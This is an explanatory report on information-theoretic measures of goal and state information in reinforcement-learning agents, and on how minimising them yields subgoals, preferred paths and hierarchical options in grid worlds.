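# How limits on information can give agents subgoals, abstractions and hierarchy

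## Goals, decisions and information measured in bits

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a person, a robot or a computer program. If an agent can pursue more than one goal, its actions depend on both its situation and its current goal. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, gives a way to measure in bits how much information about each the agent uses. Since the mid-2000s, Daniel Polani and his colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire have applied this measure to agents that must act well while using as little information as possible.

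Their work bears on an old puzzle about organised behaviour. People break a journey into legs, aim for the station before thinking about the platform, and settle on a broad plan before filling in the details. Could an agent that only economises on information develop similar subgoals and levels of decision without anyone building them in?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes how researchers in this field often take highly rewarding states as goals and states with high expected future reward as subgoals. Other methods select subgoals by a feature that the designer picked in advance, such as how often successful routes pass through a state. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, objected that every such method depends on its designer's assumptions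 about what makes a good subgoal. They proposed starting from the cost of information and seeing what structure follows.

### Entropy and mutual information

Suppose that an agent's goal is to reach one of four rooms. The entropy of the goal, H(G), measures how uncertain an observer is who knows only the probability of each room:

H(G) = −Σ p(g) log₂ p(g)

If the four rooms are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, equivalent to two yes-or-no questions. If their probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛, the entropy falls to 1.75 bits because the observer can make a better guess. If the agent always goes to the same room, the entropy is zero.

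Mutual information measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the goal G and the action A it is

I(G;A) = H(A) − H(A|G)

where H(A|G) is the uncertainty about the action that remains, on average, once the goal is known. Put two of the four equally likely rooms to the left of the agent and two to the right, and let the agent turn towards its goal. An observer who does not know the goal faces 1 bit of uncertainty about the turn, and an observer who knows it faces none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Yet the goal itself has an entropy of 2 bits. The other bit, which of the two rooms on that side the agent wants, has no bearing on the turn.

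Mutual information is never negative, is the same in both directions, and cannot exceed the entropy of either variable.

Conditional mutual information is the same measure for an observer who already knows a third variable, here the state W:

I(G;A|W) = H(A|W) − H(A|W,G)

An agent in an east-west corridor faces north or south with equal probability, and its goal lies east or west with equal probability. To reach a goal in the east, it must turn right if it faces north and left if it faces south. An observer who knows the goal but not the direction the agent faces can only guess the turn, so I(G;A) is 0. If the observer knows the direction, learning the goal takes them from complete uncertainty about the turn to none, so I(G;A|W) is 1 bit. The corridor is a spatial version of the logical operation "exclusive or", which van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*,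 uses as his example of how knowing one variable can make another informative. Knowing the goal is often of little use to an agent that does not know where it is, so the quantity at the centre of this work is conditional on the state.

### A family of decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(w′|w,a) that action a in state w leads to state w′, and a reward for each transition. The word "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

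To represent an agent with many possible goals, van Dijk uses a family of such processes that share the same states, actions and transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards. The goal g labels one reward function in the family, and the goal distribution p(g) gives the probability that the agent receives that goal. The policy becomes p(a|w,g). In van Dijk's example, a person who walks into a kitchen cannot tell from the kitchen alone whether to make tea or a sandwich, because that depends on whether the person is thirsty or hungry.

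The running example is a grid world, a floor plan of square cells in which the agent moves one cell north, east, south or west at each step. Every cell is equally likely to be the goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, except the step that enters the goal cell, which gives 0, so the best policy takes a shortest route. A reward function can also define goals other than reaching a place, such as getting away from somewhere or ending up with more food than before.

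The utility U(w,g,a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state w under goal g and follows its policy from then on:

U(w,g,a) = Σ p(w′|w,a) [ r(w,g,a,w′) + γ Σ p(a′|w′,g) U(w′,g,a′) ]

The outer sum runs over next states and the inner one over next actions. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones.

Often many policies share the highest utility. In an open room, for example, ten shortest routes lead to a cell three steps north and two steps east. A conventional solution method ranks them equally, but an agent that is penalized for using information has a reason to prefer some over others, because some of these policies require it to draw finer distinctions.

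### The parsimony hypothesis

Van Dijk and colleagues gave a biological reason for an agent to economise on information. A resting blowfly's retina uses about 10% of the fly's energy, and the human brain is estimated to use around 20% of a person's. An animal that takes in and processes only the information it needs can put the rest of its energy into survival and reproduction. They named this assumption the information parsimony hypothesis, and pointed to cave-dwelling fish, whose useless eyes have degenerated, as a parallel. Polani (2011), in *An Informational Perspective on How the Embodiment Can Relieve Cognitive Burden*, likewise inferred that the energy needed to process information creates an adaptive pressure towards parsimonious cognition.

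Van Dijk later split the idea into two hypotheses. The effectiveness hypothesis is that evolution drives a species to turn spare cognitive capacity into better performance. The parsimony hypothesis is that a species or agent is "under evolutionary pressure to degenerate sensory and cognitive capacity" and so to shed unneeded energy consumption. He pictures both on a graph with cognitive burden on the horizontal axis and performance on the vertical. The best attainable performance at each level of burden forms a rising curve that no agent can get above. An agent below the curve could perform better with the capacity it has, or equally well with less, and the two pressures move it up or to the left until it reaches the curve.

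As a claim about evolution, this is open to dispute, especially because some animal senses operate close to physical limits. The mathematics only requires using bits of information as a measure of cognitive burden. The curve is then a property of the task, and one can compute it whatever the reason for saving information.

For a single task, the method dates from 2006. *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, by Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, measured the burden as I(W;A), the information about the state that the agent's actions reflect, and looked for its lowest value at a given expected utility. In one example, an agent has two equally likely states and two actions. Action 1 is the only good choice in the first state, and both actions are equally good in the second. An agent that tosses a coin in the second state uses about 0.31 bits of state information,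 but it would perform equally well by always taking action 1, which uses none. Another example is a quiz show with a prize behind one of two doors. If one door hides 100,000 units and the other nothing, choosing the right door requires one full bit. If the other door hides 99,999 units, a strictly optimal agent still needs that bit, although hardly anyone would think the extra unit worth it. The method therefore has to allow performance slightly below the best.

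The amount of information a task requires can depend on simple features of its layout. In an empty grid of 7 by 14 cells, van Dijk found that optimal movement requires 0.35 bits of state information per step when the goal is in the north-west corner and 1.19 bits when it is in the centre. An agent can reach the corner with almost no information about its position by moving north or west at random and letting the walls stop it. With practically no state information, its expected utility is 0.67 for the corner and 0.13 for the centre, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1.

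### Relevant goal information

An agent with several possible goals also has to take account of which one it has. Relevant goal information is the least information about the goal that its choice of action must reflect, per step and on average, for it to reach a required utility C:

minimise I(G;A|W) over all policies p(a|w,g), subject to E[U(W,G,A)] ≥ C

Here E stands for the average over states, goals and actions. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, describe the quantity as the information about its current goal that an agent needs to maintain at a given state to select the appropriate action. The definition refers only to the statistical relation between goals, states and actions. It does not require the agent to represent its goal explicitly, and van Dijk and colleagues say they do not mean to imply that it does.

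The form of the best policy follows from a short calculation. Written out in full, the information term is

I(G;A|W) = Σ p(w,g) p(a|w,g) log [ p(a|w,g) / p(a|w) ]

where p(a|w) = Σ p(g|w) p(a|w,g) is the policy averaged over goals. It is what an observer would expect the agent to do in state w without knowing its goal, and one can think of it as the agent's default behaviour there. The method of Lagrange multipliers turns the constrained problem into the minimisation of a single expression:

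I(G;A|W) − β E[U(W,G,A)] + Σ λ(w,g) [ Σ p(a|w,g) − 1 ]

The trade-off parameter β sets how much performance counts against information, and the λ terms keep the probabilities in each state summing to one. Now differentiate with respect to a single p(a|w,g), holding the utilities and the probabilities of states and goals fixed. The policy occurs in the information term both directly and inside the default p(a|w). Each occurrence contributes an extra term, one equal to p(w,g) and the other to −p(w,g), and they cancel. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

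p(w,g) log [ p(a|w,g) / p(a|w) ] − β p(w,g) U(w,g,a) + λ(w,g) = 0

Dividing by p(w,g), rearranging and taking exponentials gives

p(a|w,g) = p(a|w) exp[βU(w,g,a)] / Z(w,g)

where Z(w,g) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

The exponent in this formula should contain +βU, but van Dijk prints −βU by mistake. Setting his own derivative to zero gives a plus sign, and his single-task solution and algorithm both have the plus. With a minus sign, the agent would favour the actions with the lowest utility, and would favour them more strongly as performance mattered more. The minus would be correct if U were a cost, as the corresponding quantity is in rate-distortion theory, the branch of communication theory from which the method derives.

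In this solution the agent starts from its default behaviour and departs from it in proportion to how much the goal makes a difference. A fork in a path gives a simple illustration. Let there be two equally likely goals. For each of them one turn has a utility of −3 and the other a utility of −5, and the better turn for one goal is the worse turn for the other. By symmetry the default is to take each turn half the time. The formula then gives these values, with natural logarithms in the calculation and the information converted to bits:

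| Trade-off parameter β | Probability of the better turn | Goal information (bits) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.007 | −3.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −3.24 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.98 | −3.005 |
| very large | 1.00 | 1 | −3.00 |

A little under half a bit gives about three quarters of the possible improvement, and the remaining quarter takes more than half a bit. Van Dijk and colleagues found similarly diminishing returns in a grid world of six rooms, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. Their agent reached nearly 90% of maximum performance with as little as half the goal information needed to act optimally.

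### Computing the solution

The formula does not yet give the policy outright. The default p(a|w) on its right-hand side is an average of the very policy on the left, and the utilities also depend on what the agent will do later. Polani and colleagues deal with this by alternating between the parts. They combine the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which information theorists use for rate-distortion problems, with value iteration, the standard way to compute utilities in a decision process. For goal information the procedure runs as follows:

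1. Choose a value of β. Start with a policy that gives every action the same probability, and with all utilities at zero.
2. Average the current policy over goals to obtain the default p(a|w).
3. Compute a new policy from the default and the current utilities with the formula above.
4. Update the utilities once, using the equation for U given earlier.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when neither the policy nor the utilities change by more than a small tolerance.

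Each value of β gives one point on the curve of performance against information, and sweeping β from low to high traces the whole curve. The agent acts optimally at the end where β goes to infinity. Van Dijk approximates this end with β = 10⁶, because much larger values make the exponentials numerically unstable.

With fixed utilities, the Blahut-Arimoto steps are certain to converge to the unique minimum, but no one in this line of work had proved this for the combined procedure, in which the utilities change along with the policy. Polani and colleagues report that it appeared to converge to a single solution in all their examples, and van Dijk also found that it converged well in practice. Intermediate points on a curve are therefore numerical results that are not guaranteed to be minima. The optimal end is more certain because one can calculate the best attainable utilities beforehand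 and keep them fixed. The original method also simplifies the problem by treating all states as equally likely, although a real agent's choices affect how often it is in each state.

### One bit per step

Van Dijk applied the method to a large grid world of several connected rooms, a layout that Özgür Şimşek and Andrew Barto had used earlier in research on subgoals. Any cell could be the goal, and identifying it takes 9.4 bits, which corresponds to about 680 equally likely cells. The policy that the algorithm found for optimal performance always takes a shortest route, but it uses only about 1.06 bits of goal information per step, roughly a ninth of the information needed to identify the goal.

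The number of actions explains why the figure has to be small. Conditional mutual information is the difference between H(A|W) and H(A|W,G), and since entropy is never negative, it cannot be larger than H(A|W). The entropy of a choice among four actions is at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. So

I(G;A|W) ≤ H(A|W) ≤ log₂ |A| = 2 bits

where |A| is the number of actions. Nothing in this bound depends on the number of goals. If the floor plan had twice as many cells, naming the goal would take one more bit, and the ceiling on goal information per step would still be 2. The contrast between 1.06 and 9.4 bits is thus partly a matter of arithmetic, and any agent with few actions and many goals will show something like it.

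The agent needs only about half of the 2 bits allowed by the bound, for two reasons. First, the four directions are rarely all equally likely. Van Dijk and colleagues examined this cell by cell in their six-room world. In the middle, the goal may lie on any side, so the agent needs a relatively large amount of information. Far from the middle, most goals lie in the same general direction, so the agent can usually go that way by default. Next to a wall one move is useless, and in a doorway only two are useful, which lowers H(A|W) further. Second, when a goal lies to the north-east, north and east are often equally good moves, and an agent under pressure to save information can choose whichever also suits its other goals. If going north is optimal for every goal and going east only for some, the agent can go north and ignore the goal.

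Van Dijk interprets the 1.06 bits as a lower bound on the agent's working memory, a small store separate from the lasting memory that holds the complete goal. The figure is an average, so a store of exactly that size would be too small in cells where the choice of move depends more on the goal. The agent may also still need the other eight bits or so, because the part of the goal that matters changes along the way. In one room the agent has to know which doorway to head for, and the exact position of the goal in the next room starts to affect its moves only after it goes through that doorway.

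## Subgoals as places where new goal information is needed

Relevant goal information measures how strongly the goal affects each action, but not whether successive actions depend on the same part of the goal. Van Dijk and colleagues give the example of a bee flying out to look for food. At first the bee only has to consider which patch it is heading for, and the individual food sources in the patch start to matter when it arrives. Both decisions may use the same amount of goal information, but the later one uses information that had not affected the bee's flight until then.

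They based their definition of a subgoal on this kind of change. An agent reaches a subgoal when its actions begin to depend on a part of the goal it had not yet taken into account. An information transition is a state at which the goal information in use changes sharply.

### New goal information

In van Dijk's model, the agent copies parts of its goal from lasting memory into working memory as it needs them. Some of what an action requires may already be there from earlier decisions. The new goal information at a state is the remainder:

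I_new(w_t) = I(G; A_t | past, w_t)

Here t is the step number, and "past" means all the states and actions before step t. An observer who knows the agent's policy and has watched it from the start may learn more about the goal from the agent's next action. New goal information is how much this observer learns, averaged over the pasts that can lead the agent to w_t.

The policy depends only on the current state and the goal, so the past does not help an observer who knows both of these to predict the action. It follows that

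I(G; A_t | w_t) − I(G; A_t | past, w_t) = H(A_t | w_t) − H(A_t | past, w_t)

The right-hand side measures how much the past improves a prediction of the action, and it is never negative. New goal information therefore cannot exceed the relevant goal information at the same state. The two are equal where the past does not improve the prediction.

An agent starts at a hub with four doors and never turns back. Behind each door, a corridor three cells long leads to the entrance of a room, and from the entrance the agent can reach any of four goal cells with a single move. The sixteen goal cells are equally likely, so before the agent moves, the observer has 4 bits of uncertainty about the goal. The choice of door narrows sixteen cells to four, so the new goal information at the hub is 2 bits. In the corridor the agent can only walk on, so its moves there give the observer no new information about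 the goal. The move from the entrance to the goal cell supplies the other 2 bits.

Now let one room have three quarters of the probability, and let the other three share the rest equally. The observer can guess the door fairly well, and the new information at the hub falls to

−¾ log₂ ¾ − 3 × (1/12) log₂ (1/12) ≈ 1.21 bits

| Place | New goal information, rooms equally likely (bits) | New goal information, three quarters on one room (bits) |
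|---|---|---|
| Hub | 2 | 1.21 |
| Each corridor cell | 0 | 0 |
| Room entrance | 2 | 2 |
| Whole episode | 4 | 3.21 |

If all the goals were in one room, the agent would need no goal information at the hub, even though the floor plan would be the same. So whether a place is an information transition depends on the goal distribution as well as the layout.

In a larger world the number of possible pasts multiplies with every step, and van Dijk estimates the quantity by sampling:

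1. Draw a goal at random, let the agent follow its policy, and record its path.
2. Give every goal the same probability at the start. After each recorded action, multiply the probability of each goal by p(a|w,g), the probability that the agent would have taken that action under that goal. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
3. At the state of interest, calculate the entropy of these probabilities just before the action and just after it.
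4. Average the difference over many samples.

Step 2 is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence. In the hub example with equally likely rooms, the entropy starts at 4 bits, drops to 2 with the choice of door, stays there along the corridor and drops to 0 with the last move. The transition probabilities are the same for every goal, so once the observer has seen an action, the resulting position adds no evidence about the goal. The update therefore uses only the actions. The entropy formula printed in the thesis omits the probability that should weight each logarithm in the sum over goals.

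### Goal information no longer in use

Van Dijk also defines a counterpart for information that the agent has stopped using:

I_old(w_t) = I(G; past | A_t, w_t)

This time the observer sees only the current state and action, and the quantity measures how much knowing the agent's past would add to the observer's knowledge of the goal. Van Dijk interprets it as information that mattered to earlier decisions and that the agent can now discard to free working memory.

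Suppose an agent has to ring either a high bell or a low bell, with equal probability, at the entrance to a corridor and then walk to the far end. The ringing leaves no trace. At the bells, the agent uses 1 bit of new goal information. In the corridor, it walks the same way whichever bell it rang, so its position and its step carry no information about the goal. Its past still determines the goal completely, so the discarded information in the corridor is 1 bit.

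In the hub example, by contrast, the discarded information is zero everywhere, even though the choice of door stops mattering once the agent is in the corridor. The definition covers only goal information that the present state and action do not show. Being in that corridor already shows which door the agent chose, so its past adds nothing.

The two quantities are linked. The past and the present action together tell the observer a certain amount about the goal, and one can count that amount in either order:

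I(G; past | w_t) + I_new(w_t) = I(G; A_t | w_t) + I_old(w_t)

The left side is the goal information the past has revealed plus what is new. The right side is the goal information the present action reflects plus what it leaves unused.

### Doorways and crossings in a six-room world

In 2010, van Dijk and colleagues mapped new goal information in their six-room grid world, using the optimal policy with the least relevant goal information. Their calculation included at most five past steps. New goal information was highest at doorways and corners. Cells with much new goal information also had much relevant goal information, but the reverse was not always true. The two cells with the most relevant goal information had almost equal amounts, but much more of it was new at the one directly in front of a doorway.

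In his thesis, van Dijk added a map of discarded information for a six-room world and found that the amounts of new goal information and discarded information are both high around the doorways. His explanation is that an agent in a doorway no longer needs to know which doorway to take, and soon needs to know where its goal is in the new room. He compares the discarding of information to people forgetting things as they walk through a door.

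Van Dijk found a different pattern at crossings between doorways, where an agent inside a room has to commit to one doorway or another. New goal information peaks locally there, but discarded information does not. This can happen because relevant goal information also peaks at crossings, so the action there can reflect the additional information without leaving any more of the old information unused. Van Dijk therefore distinguishes two kinds of natural subgoal. At a doorway the agent exchanges one part of the goal for another, while at a crossing it mostly adds to what it was already using.

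Part of the peak at each doorway may come from traffic rather than from a larger change at each visit. Every journey between rooms goes through a doorway, and van Dijk multiplies the value at each cell by p(w_t), the probability of finding the agent there, so that the map shows how much each cell contributes to the average. The 2010 map provides a check for new goal information, since it shows the amount per arrival and still has its largest values at doorways and corners. The thesis gives discarded information only in weighted form. Traffic is less likely to explain the contrast at the crossings, because crossings are also busy and weighting would tend to raise both quantities there.

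Which cell counts as the doorway also matters. An agent that has stepped into a narrow doorway on a shortest route can only go straight through. Unless the agent started there, this move cannot carry new information about the goal, so the new information has to come from the cells on either side.

Van Dijk explains discarded information by saying that the agent can forget which doorway it was heading for, but his formula largely leaves this out. When an agent is in a doorway, its position and direction already show that its goal lies on the far side, and the formula does not count what these show. The agent's past adds information only if it rules out some of the goals on the far side. This can happen where rooms form a loop, because agents from different starting rooms then use the same doorway for different sets of goals.

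### The total over an episode

How much new goal information does an agent need over a whole episode? The chain rule for mutual information gives the answer. According to this rule, what two variables reveal about the goal is what one of them reveals plus what the other adds:

I(G; X, Y) = I(G; X) + I(G; Y | X)

One can apply the rule to an agent's complete path, one state or action at a time. The starting state reveals nothing if the agent's starting place does not depend on its goal. Each later state adds nothing for an observer who knows the previous state and action, because the transition probabilities are the same for all goals. Only the actions contribute:

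I(G; path) = Σ I(G; A_t | past, W_t)

The sum runs over all steps, and each term is the average new goal information at that step. The left-hand side cannot exceed H(G), the entropy of the goal, and it equals H(G) when the finished path reveals the goal. In the hub example with equally likely rooms, the terms are 2, 0, 0, 0 and 2 bits, which add up to the 4 bits needed to identify one of sixteen goals.

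The total does not depend on the floor plan. For example, the sixteen goal cells could be in a row, with the agent entering at one end and walking until it stops at its goal. At the first cell, the decision whether to stop supplies only about 0.34 bits, because the agent nearly always continues. The decisions along the whole row still add up to 4 bits. The total is 4 bits only if the path reveals the goal. If stopping did not count as an action, every step would be the same move whatever the goal was, and the sum would be zero.

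An agent that must perform optimally therefore cannot reduce the total goal information it takes in if its finished path reveals the goal. It can only choose when to take in that information. The total can shrink if the agent is allowed to perform less well.

Even an agent with no reason to save information cannot avoid some spreading of goal information over time, because the number of actions limits how much each step can supply. In van Dijk's large grid world, the agent can move in four directions or stop, so the 9.4 bits that identify the goal take more than four steps to arrive on average. Pressure to save information can therefore help explain only why new information comes at some places and not at others.

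The chain rule does not limit relevant goal information in the same way, because that measure counts a bit again each time an action depends on it. *IR-VIC* (2019) contains a closely related result. In this method, an agent learns a set of distinct behaviours without being given a task, and the label of the chosen behaviour serves as the goal. Summed over all steps, the information that the actions reflect about the label is at least as large as the information that the final state contains about it. In this report's terms, this holds because relevant goal information is at least as large as new goal information at every step, and the final state is only one part of the path.

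### From information transitions to options

In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, van Dijk and Polani took the states at which new goal information becomes relevant as subgoals for the whole family of tasks, and used them to construct a hierarchical policy automatically. Researchers in reinforcement learning look for subgoals to speed up learning and to let an agent reuse skills in new tasks. They usually choose subgoals for some striking property of the transition graph, the network of states and the moves between them. The most common choice is bottleneck states, which link otherwise separate regions.

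The policy consists of options, which are sub-policies with rules for where they may start and where they stop. In the hub example, each door could have one option that starts at the hub and stops at the entrance to the room behind that door. An agent with these options chooses an option at the hub and a goal cell at the entrance, so it makes two choices instead of choosing an action five times. No goal information is lost, because the three choices in the corridor never depended on the goal.

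A list of subgoals does not determine how the agent should travel between them. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks* (2022) points out this gap in work on bottleneck states. Many methods train an option to reach its subgoal by the shortest path, and so maximise something other than the original task's reward. If part of a room carried a penalty, such an option might lead the agent through it. The paper proposes subtasks in which the option keeps maximising the original reward until it stops in a state that is sometimes of high value. An option that ends at an information transition could meet this requirement by copying the part of the optimal policy that leads there.

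A more basic limit on using information transitions for learning is that calculating new goal information requires p(a|w,g) for every goal, so someone must already have worked out how the agent should behave in all its tasks. The result can help to organise known behaviour, or perhaps to prepare the agent for further goals in the same world. It cannot help an agent that has not yet learned its way around to find subgoals.

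### Subgoals from the transition graph

Van Dijk and colleagues list many earlier ways to find subgoals. Some, including Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto's from 2001, rely on how often the agent visits each state. Others analyse the transition graph. Özgür Şimşek and Barto, for instance, characterised useful skills by betweenness, a measure of how many shortest routes run through a state. All these methods had improved learning in certain tasks, but in 2010 hardly anyone had compared their performance.

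The hub example shows how much betweenness and new goal information can differ. Its 33 cells have only one shortest route between any two of them, so a cell's betweenness is the number of pairs of other cells whose route runs through it. The hub lies on 384 of these routes. The three cells of each corridor lie on 175, 156 and 135, counting outwards from the hub, and the room entrance lies on 118. A rule that accepts only local peaks would therefore select only the hub, and any threshold low enough to include the room entrances would also include every corridor cell. New goal information, however, is as high at the entrances as at the hub, and is zero in the corridor cells.

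The count also stays the same when three quarters of the goals move to one room, but the new goal information at the hub drops from 2 bits to 1.21. This stability can be an advantage, because betweenness requires only a map, and a skill such as getting to the hub may be worth learning before anyone knows which goals will come up. New goal information reflects what the agent has to decide, given the goals it may receive.

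Betweenness and new goal information differ even more when a long corridor joins two rooms. If the rooms are the same size, the cell in the middle of the corridor has the highest betweenness, and every journey from one room to the other crosses it. Yet an agent in the corridor has no decisions to make until it reaches the other end, so the new goal information in the middle is zero. It becomes positive again at the far end, where the goal's position within the room starts to matter. In a grid world with thin walls, a doorway is a corridor one cell long, so the cells that the two methods pick out lie next to each other. The agreement between information transitions and bottleneck states in such worlds is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because the layout leaves little room for the results to differ.

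Whether a corridor should count as a subgoal depends on what the subgoal is for. A learner that explores at random will rarely get through a long corridor by chance, so a skill for reaching it could save a lot of time. But an agent that already knows the way gains nothing from consulting its goal halfway along. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the question, because a traveller may aim for the only bridge over a river even though there is nothing to decide on it.

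### An agent with one goal and a task with two keys

If an agent has only one goal, H(G) is zero, and so is every quantity in this section. By this definition, a climber who only wants to reach one summit has no subgoals, even if the route passes through three camps. One could instead calculate the new goal information over a wider set of goals the climber might have had, such as reaching neighbouring peaks. The camp where the routes to these peaks diverge would then be an information transition. But a designer would have to choose the set, and a different choice would give different subgoals, so the result would depend on the designer's assumptions, which Van Dijk and colleagues wanted to avoid.

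A different problem is that an agent may need no new goal information at a place most people would call an obvious subgoal. Suppose an agent has to collect a brass key and then a steel key to open a gate, and the hub with its four doors is behind the gate. The state includes which keys the agent holds. Whatever its goal, the agent fetches the brass key, then the steel key, and then goes to the gate. An observer can predict all of these moves, so the new goal information is zero until the agent reaches the hub, even at the brass key.

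The agent changes course when it picks up the key because its state has changed, since it now holds the key. Goal information leaves out such changes by design. If the steel key happened to lie at the hub, picking it up would coincide with an information transition, but the transition would be caused by the four doors around the hub, not by the key.

Other criteria for subgoals do pick out keys. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (2021) looks for steps of a task that have few alternative routes, so that a robot can refer to them when explaining its behaviour. In a simulated task with a key and a door, the method selected three subgoals: getting the key, passing through the door and reaching the goal. The researchers also gave pairs of subgoals to an agent that had not yet learned the task and counted the episodes it needed to learn it. Compared with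 the method's own pair, other pairs led to significantly different learning times only when both subgoals were different. A step the agent cannot avoid is useful in an explanation, and apparently in learning too, even though it involves no choice between goals.

The key task therefore shows that new goal information captures one sense of "subgoal", the point at which the agent must consult its goal again. A step that every goal requires is a subgoal in another sense, but a measure of how behaviour differs between goals cannot detect it. An information transition alone also doesn't show that the agent treats the place as a goal.

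### Information that is needed again later

The definition of discarded information can count information as discarded even when the agent will need it later. Suppose the bell example has a second pair of bells at the far end of the corridor, and the agent must ring the same bell there as at the entrance. In the corridor, the discarded information is still 1 bit, as it was with one pair of bells. By van Dijk's interpretation the agent could unload this bit, yet it will need the bit again at the end. The formula compares the goal only with the past and the present action, so it does not account for what the agent will have to do later.

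New goal information has the opposite flaw, because it leaves out information that the agent has to fetch again. It is zero at the second pair of bells, since an observer who heard the first bell already knows which one comes next. But an agent that had unloaded the bit would have to fetch it from its lasting memory again. It would copy 2 bits over the episode, although new goal information adds up to only 1 bit by the chain rule. New goal information is therefore a lower limit on what the agent has to copy, and the agent can reach this limit only if it retains whatever it will need again. This means it cannot copy as little as this formula allows while unloading as much as the other suggests.

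*IR-VIC* avoids part of this problem by ignoring the past. It identifies subgoals as states where the relevant information stays high even though training pushes it down. Both pairs of bells meet this criterion, whereas new goal information marks only those at the entrance. Counting both pairs is right for an agent with no working memory, because it has to consult its goal afresh each time. But the criterion also treats a long series of decisions that all depend on the same bit as a long series of subgoals.

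Van Dijk came across a similar problem when he gave a memory to an agent with a single task. In his example, two equally good routes lead to the goal. The correct action alternates at every step on one route and at every second step on the other, so an agent that remembers its place in the pattern needs to observe less. When he minimised the information used at each step separately, the agent did not use its memory, because storing something uses information now and saves it only later. When he also counted the information the agent would need in future steps, it began to use its memory, and the state information it required fell from 0.875 bits per step to 0.7 with two memory states and to 0.23 with four.

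As van Dijk points out, this calculation puts no penalty on using memory. Between the two pairs of bells, that penalty determines whether the agent should keep the bit or fetch it again. Suppose the penalty is c for copying one bit from lasting memory and s for holding that bit in working memory for one step. If the corridor takes L steps, the agent does better to keep the bit as long as L × s is less than c. In a longer corridor, it does better to forget the bit and fetch it again. The agent then has to consult its goal at the second pair of bells, although its new goal information there is still zero.

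## How information costs shape routes and intermediate destinations

An agent with several equally good routes can use less goal information by choosing among them so that its behaviour varies as little as possible between goals. Relevant goal information measures departures from the agent's default behaviour, so it would be zero if the agent acted the same way for every goal.

### Preferred paths

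Suppose an agent has four equally likely goals. From its present cell, two of them require a move north and one requires a move east. For the fourth, north and east are equally good. The goal information at this cell depends on what the agent does when it has the fourth goal:

| Behaviour for the fourth goal | Goal information (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always east | 1.00 |
| Always north | 0.81 |
| North half the time | 0.70 |
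| North two thirds of the time | 0.69 |

The agent uses the least goal information when it goes north two thirds of the time, which matches the mix of moves for the other three goals. Tossing a coin uses less goal information than always going north, so an agent that saves goal information doesn't always become more predictable. The agent would settle on a single move only if the other three goals all required that move.

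Van Dijk mapped where this pressure leads an agent in his large grid world of connected rooms. Under the optimal policy with the least goal information, the agent is especially likely to be in a direct line with one or more doorways, so its most frequent positions form a lattice. He calls this ritualised behaviour. He also mapped an agent that picks at random among the optimal moves. Both agents take shortest routes and have to use the same doorways, so they differ only in how they choose between equally short routes. The maps use a logarithmic scale, which makes differences between rarely visited cells easier to see, so they are better evidence of where the agent prefers to go than of how strong the preference is.

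The agent on these paths still makes a decision in every cell. In *On information-optimal scripting of actions*, Riegler and Polani (2019) considered a stricter kind of ritual, a script, which is a fixed sequence of actions that an agent carries out without decisions in between. They asked whether scripts reduce the relevant information a task requires, given that the agent must still decide when to start one.

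### Exchanging knowledge of place for knowledge of the goal

An agent may find it harder to obtain information about its surroundings than about its goal, or the other way round. Van Dijk represented this with a weight α between 0 and 1:

minimise α I(W;A|G) + (1 − α) I(G;A|W), subject to a required utility

A high α penalizes information about the state more heavily, and a low α penalizes information about the goal more heavily. In his six-room world, changing α made no difference when the agent had to perform optimally. When it could perform less well, the agent could reach the same utility with different mixtures of state and goal information, using less of whichever was penalized more and more of the other. One way to understand this is that an agent allowed to make some mistakes can choose which kind to make. An agent that knew its position more precisely could take less account of its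 goal, and vice versa.

Van Dijk expects no exchange at the optimum because the relevant amount of information is necessary, however heavily it is penalised. This holds for each kind of information separately, but a single policy may not be able to minimise both. Suppose an agent is in an open square room, halfway along either the west or the east wall, and its goal is halfway along either the north or the south wall. All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent first moves north or south, towards the goal, the move reflects 1 bit about the goal and nothing about the agent's position. If it first moves away from the wall, towards the centre, the move reflects 1 bit about its position and nothing about the goal. Both moves are on a shortest route, so for this decision the agent can exchange one kind of information for the other without any loss. The rule from the six-room world therefore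 does not hold everywhere.

### Counting future information

The calculations so far leave out the information an agent will need after its current move. Van Dijk illustrates the problem with a driver who has to get to the other side of a city. The road into the centre is straight ahead and requires no thought, but many difficult crossings follow. To get on the ring road, the driver must first get through a complicated roundabout, but the rest of the journey is easy. A driver who tries to save effort only at the present junction will go through the centre.

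Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, therefore added up the information an agent will use from its present state onwards. Their agent has a single task, so its policy is p(a|w), and its default p(a) is the average of this policy over the states it visits. In the form that van Dijk later gave it, look-ahead information is

I_ahead(w) = Σ p(a|w) log [ p(a|w) / p(a) ] + γ Σ p(w′|w) I_ahead(w′)

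The first term is the information about the state that the agent uses for its present action. The second is what it can expect to use later, with the discount factor γ. Look-ahead relevant information is the lowest value of this total at a given level of performance. The corresponding policy is

p(a|w) = p(a) exp[ βU(w,a) − γ Σ p(w′|w,a) I_ahead(w′) ] / Z(w)

An action becomes less likely if it leads to states from which the agent will need a lot of information.

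In one of van Dijk's examples, two equally short routes lead to a goal. One requires the agent to alternate between two actions, while the other allows either action at every step. The original method chose at random between the routes and used a third of a bit per step. Recalculating how often the agent visits each state did not help when the calculation started from a random policy. With look-ahead information, the agent repeated one action along the easier route and used no state information.

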